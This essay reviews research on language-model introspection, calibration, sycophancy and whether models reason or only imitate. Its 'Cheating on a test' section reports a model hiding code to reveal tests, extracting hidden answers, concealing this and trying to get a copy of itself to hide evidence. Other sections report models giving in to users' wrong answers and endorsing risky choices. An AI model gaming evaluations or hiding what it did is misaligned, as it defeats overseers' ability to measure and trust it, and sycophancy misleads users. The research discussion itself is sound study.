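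Much of the research on calibration in language models starts from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 paper by Kadavath and colleagues. According to Lindsey's summary in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Kadavath and colleagues found that the probabilities larger models gave to their answers were reasonably well calibrated if the options were in the right format, and that further training could teach a model to predict whether it knew an answer.

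The probability a model gives to an answer is different from the confidence it expresses in words. Researchers can read the probability from the network's output even if the model cannot report it. In 2022, Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its uncertainty in words, and it remained moderately well calibrated on unfamiliar kinds of question. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) review this work and later studies in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, including one from 2025 that found reasoning models better at expressing their confidence. They conclude that models can estimate whether their answers are likely to be correct, but that calibration often depends on the prompt or extra training.

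Prediction training partly explains why models are calibrated at all. If a certain token comes next in 80% of similar contexts, the average loss is

−0.8 log p − 0.2 log(1 − p),

which is 0.50 when the model gives that token a probability of 0.8, 0.59 at 0.6 and 0.64 at 0.95. Learning to predict text therefore rewards well-calibrated probabilities, although they concern what the text says, which may be false.

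A model can also be well calibrated without examining itself. A teacher who knows a pupil's record can often predict which exam questions the pupil will get wrong. Similarly, a model might be less confident about a question simply because the subject looks obscure. Lindsey mentions a case in which the mechanism for assessing whether a model knew about something seemed to work separately from the mechanism for retrieving the facts.

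### What an outside observer can't see

Introspection here means access to one's own states that an observer of one's outputs lacks. Aoki and colleagues give the example of hunger. You can know that you are hungry without observing your own behaviour, while other people have to infer it from what you do or say.

Some researchers think this definition is too strict. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comsa and Shanahan (2025) propose a "lightweight" version that only requires a self-report to give insight into how the model works, based on its internal activity at the time. They reported that a model could correctly identify its own temperature, or randomness setting, after writing a sentence.

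Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that anyone could have made the same inference. Models generally reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence, whatever the setting was, and a low temperature when asked for a "factual" one. A different model that saw the same prompt and sentence did just as well. Song and colleagues therefore count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

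A model can find some mistakes without introspection in this strict sense, by rereading its text as a writer rereads a draft. Any other competent reader could find those mistakes too. Privileged access would be most useful when a model is unsure of something but its text doesn't show it.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) tested 21 open models for privileged access to their own knowledge of grammar and word prediction. The researchers chose these areas because a model's knowledge of both can be measured directly from the probabilities it gives to strings of words. They also asked the models questions, such as whether a sentence was grammatical, and counted the answers as introspective only to the extent that they predicted the model's own probabilities better than a nearly identical model's answers would. The models failed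 this test. The comparison was needed because similar models may predict each other without introspection, just as two people who grew up in the same village will agree about most sentences and can predict each other's reactions without access to each other's minds.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than a different model trained on that behaviour did. This might be introspection, but it might also be because a model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. The advantage disappeared when models had to predict whether a user's hints would influence their answers. This gap is serious because someone who wants to guard against a bias has to know when it is likely to affect them.

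### Planting a thought

It is hard to check a model's report about its internal state when nobody knows what that state is. Lindsey dealt with this by putting a known state into the model, a method he calls concept injection:

1. Record the network's activity just before the model responds to "Tell me about bread", and subtract its average activity for many other words. The remaining pattern represents bread.
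2. Tell the model that researchers can inject thoughts into its network, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
3. In some trials, add the bread pattern to one layer of the network while the model reads the question and answers it.
4. Count a success only if the answer is coherent, claims to detect a thought, and names the right concept, and if the claim comes before any mention of the concept.

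The last condition excludes cases in which the model draws a conclusion from its own words. In one trial using the pattern for amphitheatres, Claude Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, described its state as "my typical amphitheaters", remarked that this was odd and changed its answer. Anyone reading the text could have become suspicious at the same point.

Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the publicly released models never claimed to detect one, so their true rate of false alarms is probably below about 3%. Lindsey also injected the patterns while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and this did not make the model say yes more often. In another version, he invited the model to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so it could talk about bread without claiming a detection. It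 still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. Depending on the layer, Qwen3 235B reported an injection in up to 53.9% of its usable answers, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9%. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 were "apple". If the model could detect which concept the researchers had injected, we would expect its wrong guesses to be related to the right answer. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects that something is unusual and then largely makes up what it is.

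They also found that Lindsey's control for a tendency to say yes was not strict enough for these models. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that *another* model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Even at one of the more convincing settings, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect its own injections more often than that, so it does seem to detect some of them, but far fewer than the raw figures suggest.

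*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026) traces part of the mechanism in a smaller open model, Gemma 3 27B. When asked whether it detects an injected thought, the model says no by default. Some features respond to many different injected patterns and suppress the features that produce this denial. The base model did not distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one. It claimed to detect a thought in about 40% of the former and 42.3% of the latter.

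In OLMo, the ability appeared during preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. When Macar and colleagues trained an earlier version on the better answers alone, false alarms still outnumbered detections. This is fairly good evidence against imitation as the explanation. The model could have learned from human text how people talk about their thoughts, so if the ability were imitation, copying good answers should have been enough to reproduce it.

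Other training seems to hide the ability. Macar and colleagues suspected that models learn to deny having thoughts much as they learn to refuse requests, so they removed the internal pattern associated with refusal from Gemma. Its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. A model may therefore register an injection even when it denies detecting one.

Injected patterns don't occur in ordinary use, so the experiments may reveal little about naturally occurring states. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) reports that, in models trained to report on internal signals, the components that responded to injected signals also helped to report natural ones, though the overlap was only moderate. The results don't show whether models without this training have privileged access to their own states.

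### What a model can put into words

Haiku added 36 and 59 by one method but described another. One possible explanation, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), is that a model can report only a small part of its activity. For each word in the vocabulary, Gurnee and colleagues calculated which pattern of activity makes a model more likely to say that word, now or later, averaged across a thousand texts. Together, these patterns account for at most a tenth of the variation in any layer's activity.

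When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, the pattern for "soccer" was active just before it answered "Soccer". When they replaced that pattern with the one for "rugby", it answered "Rugby". They also split the model's representation of each concept into the part made of these patterns and the remainder. The first part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the total variation, but swapping it put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

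Some of a language model's internal activity never appears in the text it writes. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. As Sonnet wrote the word "crookedly", the pattern for "nine" appeared in one layer and the pattern for "seven" appeared in a later one.

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) distinguish the ability to make information available for reasoning and report from the ability to monitor oneself, which includes detecting errors and knowing what one doesn't know. They think Gurnee and colleagues have good evidence of the first ability but only "preliminary signatures" of the second. One such signature is that the word "damn" became active when the model failed to suppress a thought it had been told not to have.

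A person might well write "damn" at such a moment, so the model could have learned the association from text. But the word was active internally whether or not the model wrote it, so it isn't there for the reader's benefit. Researchers could test whether this activity is part of a monitoring process by removing it and seeing whether the model gets worse at noticing or repairing its failures. Dehaene and Naccache also ask whether the reportable patterns represent the model's confidence.

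### Changing an internal state on purpose

A system that monitors itself might also be able to control what it monitors. Lindsey told models to think about aquariums while copying an unrelated sentence, and their internal pattern for aquariums was stronger than when he told them not to think about them. But the instruction mentioned aquariums, so the models could respond to it without detecting their own states.

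Aoki and colleagues removed that clue. They borrowed a method from neuroscience in which people learn to change their brain activity by trying to enlarge a circle on a screen, without being told what makes it grow. Four open models each repeated one fixed sentence 50 times. After each repetition, the model received a score from 0 to 100, which a probe calculated from its internal activity. The probe might, for example, use that activity to measure how positive the sentence was. In some sessions a more positive state scored higher, in others a more negative one did, and in the rest the scores were random.

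A model that could control the state should have moved it in opposite directions in the first two conditions. At the middle layer, the activity became more positive in all three conditions, including the one with random scores. Across all the models, layers and types of sentence, 45 of 120 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference in the right direction. The effects were small, and more than half of the significant results came from a single set of sentences. For sentences that were true or false, only 8 of 40 comparisons were significant.

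This result is weak evidence that models lack such control. The probes were right only 73.1% of the time on average, so they gave the models rather noisy feedback, and Aoki and colleagues accept that a model could have the ability and still fail. But the result undermines Ji-An and colleagues' earlier claim that models can control their internal activity through feedback. In their experiment, the examples made it obvious what kind of sentence would score well.

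### Talking to oneself

People often control themselves by talking to themselves, silently or aloud. In *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner thinks language models could play the part of this self-talk in a larger system. He doesn't think a model trained only to predict text is a rational agent, because it has no lasting memories, stable goals or emotions. It may reply angrily to an insult, but if someone deletes the insult from the conversation, its next replies will no longer be angry.

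Buckner draws on a disagreement between two psychologists about young children who talk to themselves. Jean Piaget thought this was immature conversation that children grow out of, while Lev Vygotsky thought it helped them solve problems and later became silent inner speech. A child learning to tie her shoes has to remember the order of the steps and keep her mind on the task, and a rhyme about rabbit ears helps with both.

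The rhyme guides what the child does next rather than describing her mental state. A model's "let me check that" could similarly lead it to check, even if nothing like doubt came before the words. Inner speech could therefore provide some self-control without introspection, but only if the words affect what the model does next, and many written steps have no such effect.

But the rhyme always goes in the same order, while a reasoner has to decide when to check an answer. To do that, it needs some way to detect that an answer is doubtful, and talking to itself can't replace that ability. Buckner's larger system might help, because a separate memory or planning component could contradict the language model's output. In a model that only talks to itself, the same network produces both the mistake and the check. Buckner says his criticisms fit models like GPT-3 better than later ones, and developers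 now often give models memory and tools.

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that a model's self-reports would not be commitments even if they were perfectly accurate. When a person says "I'm sure", others can challenge her, and she bears the consequences if she is wrong. Fenoglio thinks no test of a model's abilities could show that it makes such a commitment, because a commitment depends on one's position in a social practice. This may be right about responsibility, but a system can find and fix a mistake without anyone holding it responsible.

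### Do models use what they detect?

In his most relevant experiment, Lindsey asked a model for the word that came to mind when it read a sentence, then replaced its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say "bread", the model usually said the word was an accident. If he had injected the pattern of internal activity for "bread" while the model was reading the sentence, without asking it to look for injected thoughts, it was more likely to accept the word as its own and sometimes invented a reason for it. Injecting the pattern after the word had no such effect. The model was therefore comparing the word with its earlier internal activity, which is a useful way to catch unintended outputs, though researchers can fool it.

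Models seem to do much worse when no question points them to the problem. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the injected concept. A model may also hold information about a mistake without using it. Bangera and Gupta trained probes that found signs of planted mistakes, but that doesn't show that the model used this information.

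Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, call what current models have "quasi-introspection". They reserve "introspection" for a system that can recover an adequate description of its own workings and use it to simulate and change itself. People can't do that either, so the standard suits machines that redesign themselves better than it suits a reasoner looking for a mistake in a proof.

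A reasoner of that kind needs only a signal of doubt that makes it recheck its work. R1 tends to reconsider more when it is less confident, which may be a sign of this, but hard questions might cause both the uncertainty and the reconsidering. Researchers could test the link directly by using concept injection to add a pattern for doubt at a correct step, or remove it at a wrong one, and see whether the model checks its work more or less often.

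## Do language models follow reasons when something else is rewarded?

Noticing that an answer is doubtful helps only if the model acts on the doubt, and its training may have rewarded something else. People who rate answers may prefer agreement to correction, and a program may get full marks on a test without doing its job. Such conflicts can show whether a model behaves as if it cares about truth, whether or not caring needs a living body. A model that behaves this way will keep a well-supported answer when someone merely insists that it is wrong, and give up a bad one when someone offers a good reason.

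### Speech that is indifferent to truth

In his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished liars, who have to keep track of the truth in order to lead people away from it, from bullshitters, who don't care whether what they say is true. His example of a bullshitter is a Fourth of July speaker who goes on about his great and blessed country. The speaker wants the audience to think of him as a patriot, and isn't trying to deceive anyone about American history.

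Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied this idea to chatbots in *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024). They dislike the word "hallucination" for a model's false statements because it suggests that the model normally perceives the world correctly. In their view, a model produces true and false sentences in the same way, by generating text that resembles human writing. They call speech without concern for truth "soft bullshit". "Hard bullshit" also requires an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims. They think chatbots produce at least the soft kind.

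*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that training on human ratings rewards fluency, helpfulness and tone but not truth. This is too strong, because raters often mark down answers they know to be false, and reinforcement learning on checkable problems rewards correct answers directly. A much more defensible claim is that ratings reward answers for sounding correct as well as for being correct.

*Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) argues that what training rewards doesn't settle how a model works. A television forecaster whose pay depends on audience figures may still work from pressure maps, because accurate forecasts keep people watching. We would have to see what she does when the audience wants sunshine and the maps show rain to find out whether she cares about the weather.

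One way to measure indifference to the truth is to compare what a speaker claims with how likely the speaker thinks it is. A car dealer who tells every customer that the brakes are sound, whether he puts the chance at 95% or 5%, is indifferent. A dealer who always says the opposite of what he believes is not indifferent, because his claims depend on his beliefs. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) introduces a "Bullshit Index" to measure this in language models. It reports that models trained on human feedback show greater indifference and more paltering, which means misleading people with true statements.

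### Keeping an answer under pressure

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to side with the user regardless of who is right. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, tested eight recent models with their reasoning modes switched off. They first asked a question without suggesting an answer. Over the next three messages, the user pushed one answer more and more directly, with lines such as "I'm actually pretty sure the answer is X". When the question had a known answer, the user pushed a wrong one. The table shows how often models that did not endorse the user's answer at first endorsed it by the end.

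| What the user pushed | What a model needs to check it | Model agreed by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer about an established fact | Knowledge of the fact | 1.3% |
| Wrong answer to an easy logic-puzzle question | One clue | 6.4% |
| Wrong answer to a hard logic-puzzle question | 4 to 16 clues together | 29.7% |
| Exact figure for something unmeasured or nonexistent | No check available | 8.0% |
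| One side of a policy dispute | No check available | 13.1% |
| A personal choice | No check available | 77.0% |

Each easy question was paired with a hard one about the same puzzle, so the hard questions did not just have longer texts. For example, a user might insist that the Dane owns the dog. In an easy question, a single clue rules this out, but in a hard one the model has to combine a dozen clues to see the contradiction. Every model gave in to the user more often on the hard questions.

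The models adopted the user's answer mostly when they didn't know the correct one. On hard puzzle questions, they did so in 3.5% of conversations when they could reliably solve the question, compared with 35.5% when they could not. Yang and colleagues then ran two of the models at maximum reasoning. The share of hard questions that GPT-5.6 Luna solved rose from 24.4% to 98.1%, and neither model adopted a wrong answer to any puzzle or equation. A model that doesn't know the answer has some reason to listen to a confident user, though it would do better to admit that it doesn't know.

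Personal choices are harder to interpret because what someone wants is itself a reason for or against a choice. So agreeing with a user who keeps saying what she wants isn't always sycophantic. But these choices concerned mental health, and in 53 of the 303 conversations where a model offered crisis resources, it also endorsed the choice. With more reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5's rate of endorsement fell from 44.2% to 25.2%, but Luna's stayed at about 90%.

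Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, measured uncertainty directly. They asked a model the same multiple-choice question 50 or 100 times and calculated

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of attempts that gave each answer. H is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 1 if it divides its answers equally between two. They then suggested a new, wrong option and invited the model to keep its answer or switch. Llama 3.3 70B switched on 7.0% of economics questions where H was 0 and 77.2% of those where it was higher. GPT-5.4 still switched on 5.5% to 16.6% of the questions it had answered identically all 50 times, depending on the subject. Its first answer was not always right, but a bare suggestion gave it little reason to change.

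Four messages may also be too few to show how often models give in. In Yang and colleagues' test, 84% of the lasting concessions began after the first push. *SPINE* (2026) used longer conversations and found that every model gave in more often as the turns increased. The models resisted unethical claims better than false factual ones. *SPINE* attributes this to training, which penalises endorsing stereotypes but doesn't similarly teach models to defend a fact against a persistent user.

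Training can reduce some kinds of sycophancy more than others. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) trained five models to resist pressure. The models became 15 to 17 percentage points less likely to go along with an answer the user suggested in the question, but at most 4 points less likely to give in when challenged afterwards.

### Changing an answer for a good reason

A model that never changed its mind would get a perfect score on Yang and colleagues' puzzles, because the user was always wrong. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls a change from right to wrong under pressure "regressive" and a change from wrong to right "progressive", and treats only the first as clearly an error. But a model that adopts a correct answer only because someone insists on it isn't following reasons either.

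In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) asked six older models whether hotel reviews were genuine and then contradicted every answer. The models went from right to wrong in 19.4% of trials and from wrong to right in 6.1%. People do only slightly better than chance at this task, so the models may have had little basis for their answers. The figures are also inconsistent, because changes of that size would lower accuracy by 13.3 points, but the paper reports a fall of 6.3.

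The user gave no real argument in these tests, but Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave people and models arguments to judge in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated an unfamiliar scientific or technological subject, such as the history of supersonic airliners, with one defending a true statement and the other a false one. The judges chose between the statements before and after reading the debate.

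People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It did not improve when a single adviser argued for one answer instead, so hearing both sides seems to have mattered. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, a drop that could be due to chance. Weaker models showed no comparable gains in most of the other settings.

The paper's title overstates the contrast. GPT-5.2 began with far fewer errors than people did, and the debate removed a net total of about 37% of them, compared with about 28% for people. The human judges started with low accuracy partly because Carro and colleagues arranged for about half of them to hold a false belief about the subject. So both people and at least one model can change their minds for good reasons on this test.

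*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared eight models with people on ChangeMyView, an online forum where users say which replies persuaded them. The models' judgments about when an argument should change a belief agreed only slightly with the users' reports. Some models were more resistant to arguments than the users were, and others were more receptive. But bad arguments can persuade people, so a model's disagreement with the users is not always a mistake.

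### Cheating on a test

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, the estimated time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it could not get a reliable figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task rules out. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that specified the expected answer.

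Sol's time horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted these attempts as failures and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes, though the higher figure is well beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Leaving the attempts out gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement.

Sol's cheating counts against the idea that its behaviour was directed at doing the assigned task properly, but it is not evidence that Sol lacks intelligence. A pupil who steals the answer key may be able to do the sums, and finding the key can take more ingenuity than doing them. If rationality includes acting suitably given one's goals, as Stanovich holds, cheating might even be rational for a system whose goal is the score.

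A more innocent explanation is that Sol sometimes misunderstood the task. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of a task can influence how often a model cheats. A programmer told only to "make the tests pass" might also look for a shortcut. If one clear sentence forbidding shortcuts were enough to stop Sol, that would support this explanation for some of the cheating. Concealment is harder to explain as a misunderstanding, because someone who thinks a shortcut is allowed has no reason to hide it. METR mentions that Sol concealed misbehaviour, and that OpenAI had reported attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. Even this doesn't show what the model wanted, since it could have learned from human text how people behave after doing something forbidden.

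### Consistency as a minimum

Some failures of rationality show up without any pressure or reward, because a person's opinions conflict with one another. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 60% chance of no rain. A ticket that pays £1.00 if it rains is then worth £0.60 to her, and so is a ticket that pays £1.00 if it doesn't. She buys both:

cost = 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.20

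return = 1.00, whatever the weather

loss = 1.20 − 1.00 = 0.20

If she had given each outcome a 40% probability, she would have been willing to sell both tickets for a total of £0.80 and then had to pay out £1.00. She avoids a sure loss only if the two probabilities add up to 100%. In practice she could refuse to bet, but her opinions would still conflict, and anyone could see that without knowing the outcome.

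Preferences can conflict too. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea might pay a penny for each swap and end up with the drink she started with. But rationality requires more than consistency, since a consistent person can still be certain of something false, such as that it rains every day in Cairo.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 models for consistent preferences over 500 outcomes, including "You receive a pet parrot". They showed a model two outcomes at a time and made it choose one. They then fitted a model in which each outcome, x, has an average value, μ, and some random variation, σ². The probability that the language model prefers x to y is

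P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ converts a difference into a probability. If x is worth 1 more than y and each has a variance of 0.5, the probability is Φ(1), or 84%.

In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes formed a circle like the one with the drinks. Choosing by coin toss would produce a circle 25% of the time. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models, and the fitted values predicted 94.4% of the choices that the researchers had held back.

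Critics pointed out that some models tend to pick whichever option comes first. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and averaged the results, so a model that always picked the first option would seem indifferent. They replied to the critics that an indifferent chooser has to pick something, and always taking the first option is one way to do it. This is reasonable when the options are about equal, but it makes indifference hard to distinguish from not considering the options at all. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) raise a similar concern that, in surveys of models' cultural values, an apparent property of the model may come from the design of the test.

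A model may also rank outcomes consistently without acting on that ranking. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports a gap between models' fitted preferences and their behaviour. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found that preferences inferred from models' choices with uncertain outcomes described their later actions much better than the preferences the models stated.

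Models do worse when they have to say how much better one thing is than another. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models for numerical judgments about flights, apartments and hotels, such as what a particular person would pay. In an invented example, a model says that someone would pay £40 to switch from flight A to B, £40 to switch from B to C, but only £50 to switch from A to C. The ranking is consistent, but the first two amounts imply that the last should be £80. Ford and colleagues found large inconsistencies that no single set of values could reproduce. These judgments concerned other people's preferences, so they don't contradict Mazeika and colleagues' results, but they show that consistency on one kind of question need not extend to another.

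People are not fully consistent either. According to *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues found that ChatGPT made more coherent budget decisions than human subjects. Consistency is therefore a poor way to tell real reasoners from imitations. A model could also have learned a stable ranking from text, since people nearly always write about peace as better than war.

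### People and models on the same tests

*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared models with published human results in six fields, from psychology to game theory. The more advanced models, such as GPT-4o, beat people on puzzles like the bat and ball problem. They were also less prone to most decision biases, which in this test included the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of thinking two things are more likely to be true together than one of them alone. People did better at inductive, deductive and causal reasoning. These models are now old, and Zhou and colleagues warn that the models may have seen similar questions in training.

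Nearly all the models scored below people in game theory, but this partly reflects how the test defines rationality. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Zhou and colleagues counted betrayal as the rational choice in this game. In another part of the test, they rewarded cooperation in repeated games, and nearly all the models outscored people. A tendency to cooperate could therefore make the same model look less rational than people in one part and more rational in the other.

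In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi describes an experiment in which he and his colleagues asked 50 people and six models to rate the credibility of news sources and justify their ratings. The models often reached conclusions similar to people's, but their justifications relied on patterns in language, whereas people referred to facts, earlier events and their own experience. Quattrociocchi calls it "epistemia" when an observer can't distinguish simulated knowledge from real knowledge.

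The experiment shows that people and models write different things when they explain a judgment. It is weaker evidence about how they reached the judgment, since Haiku's account of its addition was wrong and people often misidentify their own reasons too. Quattrociocchi also claims that a model can't form beliefs, revise them or check its output against the world. The experiment doesn't establish this, and a model with a search engine can look up whether a reported event happened. He has better support for his claim that a fluent explanation is little evidence that anyone has checked the facts.

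Human judgment is not always a clear standard for evaluating models. In *The Counterexample Game* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 accepted 60% of a set of proposed counterexamples to definitions, while five people accepted 32% on average. The people disagreed a good deal among themselves, and Opus agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another, so its higher acceptance rate doesn't clearly show that it was gullible.

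People also give up right answers for approval. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, after a group of actors all gave the same wrong answer. People went along with the group about a third of the time, though they hardly ever made the mistake alone. Afterwards, some said they had doubted their own eyes, and others said they had known the group was wrong but hadn't wanted to stand out. Yang and colleagues compare the first reaction to a model deferring on puzzles it can't solve, and the second to a model endorsing personal choices. Asch's subjects faced a unanimous group and the models faced one user, so the figures don't show that models are less conformist than people.

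Occasional sycophancy doesn't prove that models are incapable of caring about truth, just as Asch's experiment doesn't prove it of people. We judge people's failures against what they do in other situations. A man who goes along with a group's wrong answer about the length of a line will still measure a shelf twice before he cuts it, because a wrong length would ruin the shelf. Sycophancy would therefore count more heavily against a model if it persisted when the model knew the answer, had been clearly told to be accurate and could see that a mistake would harm the user.

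## What evidence would separate imitation from rationality?

An observation helps us choose between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than under the other. A wet pavement is poor evidence of overnight rain if the council washes the streets every morning. Similarly, when a model doesn't know the answer and gives in to a user, we learn little about whether it cares about truth, because a careful reasoner might have deferred too.

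The rule for how far an observation should move us is

odds after = odds before × P(observation if rational) / P(observation if imitating).

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing a piece of evidence if the model is rational, divided by the probability of seeing it if the model is an imitator. Suppose we think it equally likely that a model really corrects its errors and that it only imitates people who do. Suppose also that a rational model would write "let me check" in 90% of its solutions and an imitator in 85%. If the model writes the phrase in a solution, the likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.85, or about 1.06, and the probability that the model is rational rises from 50% to about 51%.

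Suppose that we plant an error in the model's work, and that a rational system would repair it 80% of the time and an imitator 20%. If the model repairs the error, the likelihood ratio is 0.80 / 0.20 = 4, which raises the probability that the model is rational from 50% to 80%. If it fails to, the ratio is 0.20 / 0.80 = ¼, which lowers that probability from 50% to 20%.

Two repairs would multiply the odds by 16 only if the second is as hard for an imitator as the first. A model that has learned from worked examples to fix sign errors in algebra will fix two of them as easily as one, so varying the errors is better than repeating the test.

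These percentages are invented, and in practice the imitator's are the hardest to estimate. If an imitator could copy anything a rational system does, as some people think, the ratio is always 1, and neither a model's successes nor its failures are evidence about whether it is rational. People who hold this view still often cite models' mistakes as evidence that they aren't rational.

### The mimicry argument

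*The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness* (Schwitzgebel and Pober, 2026) explains why copied signs are weak evidence. A rattlesnake's rattle is a good sign of venom. Gopher snakes aren't venomous, but they evolved to make a similar sound by shaking their tails in dry brush, because other animals avoid rattlesnakes. Their sound is therefore not evidence of venom. A simpler case is a toy that says "hello" because children take the word as a greeting, though the toy has no intention to greet anyone.

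Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that language models are mimics. When ChatGPT writes that Sacramento is the capital of California, the best explanation is that people write this and that readers will understand it. If people had written something else, the model would have too, even if Sacramento were still the capital. We therefore can't infer that a model is conscious from its humanlike text, the way we could with a person. The argument gives us reason to doubt that the model is conscious but doesn't show that it isn't, because a mimic may happen to have the feature it imitates, just as a parrot that copies its group's call usually does belong to the group.

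Copying makes a system *without* the feature more likely to show the sign, which brings the likelihood ratio close to 1. This applies to rationality as well as consciousness when the evidence is a phrase such as "wait" or "I want to get this right". It applies much less to what a system achieves. A hoverfly has a wasp's stripes and no sting, but it really flies. Repairing an error is more like flying than having stripes, at least if the model couldn't have copied the repair from its training text.

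Schwitzgebel and Pober don't count all copying as mimicry. Someone who follows another person's route across stepping stones to keep her feet dry is copying something that works, and she isn't doing it for an audience. They also accept that models move away from pure mimicry when developers reward them for correct answers, though they think copying human text is still the core of how current models work. They add that if an observer is demanding enough, a mimic could satisfy the observer only by acquiring the real feature. Nobody agrees on what such an observer should look for in the case of consciousness, but we have a much better idea of what to look for in the case of error correction.

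*Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) argues that if two systems perform identically on every measure, it is inconsistent to credit only one with consciousness. Schwitzgebel and Pober reply that a system's history affects what we should believe about it. They would presume consciousness in an alien who stepped out of a spaceship and greeted us, but not in a robot designed to copy us, even if the robot behaved just as well.

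Gilestro also thinks many people would credit one of today's language models with more intelligence if it had arrived on an alien probe. He accepts that a model's history is evidence, but asks how much weight it should keep as other evidence accumulates. The formula suggests that knowing a model learned from human text should make us discount only the behavior that copying that text would produce.

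### The mimicry trap

Gilestro's worry is about people who discount everything. By the "mimicry trap" he means assuming that a certain kind of thing can't be intelligent, seeing it do something that would count as intelligent in anything else, and then calling this imitation in a way that no evidence could change. He suggests seven questions for finding out whether a sceptic has fallen into it:

1. What evidence would change your mind?
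2. Are you saying that the system lacks something nobody can observe?
3. Does your conclusion follow from what the system is, whatever it does?
4. Would you apply the same standard to people?
5. Did you drop an earlier criterion once machines had met it?
6. Do you object to how the system got its result, rather than to the result?
7. Do you treat having learned from data as a disqualification?

Gilestro thinks a bad answer to any of the first three questions shows that someone is in the trap. Bad answers to the other four count only as part of a pattern, because any one of those objections may be fair. For example, Ned Block's conversation machine shows that it can be right to object to how a system works. Anyone who tests a model should also check whether the answers were in its training data.

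Gilestro applies the fourth question to the study of news sources that Walter Quattrociocchi described. By his account, the six models agreed with expert ratings 85% to 97% of the time, while the human subjects did no better than chance, yet the researchers called the models' performance an illusion of knowledge. He is right that this looks like a double standard, but a good score can come from a bad method. Someone who rated newspapers by their typeface might also agree with the experts, until a dishonest paper copied a respectable one's design. Researchers can find out whether models or people rely on such surface cues by testing both on cases where the cues are misleading.

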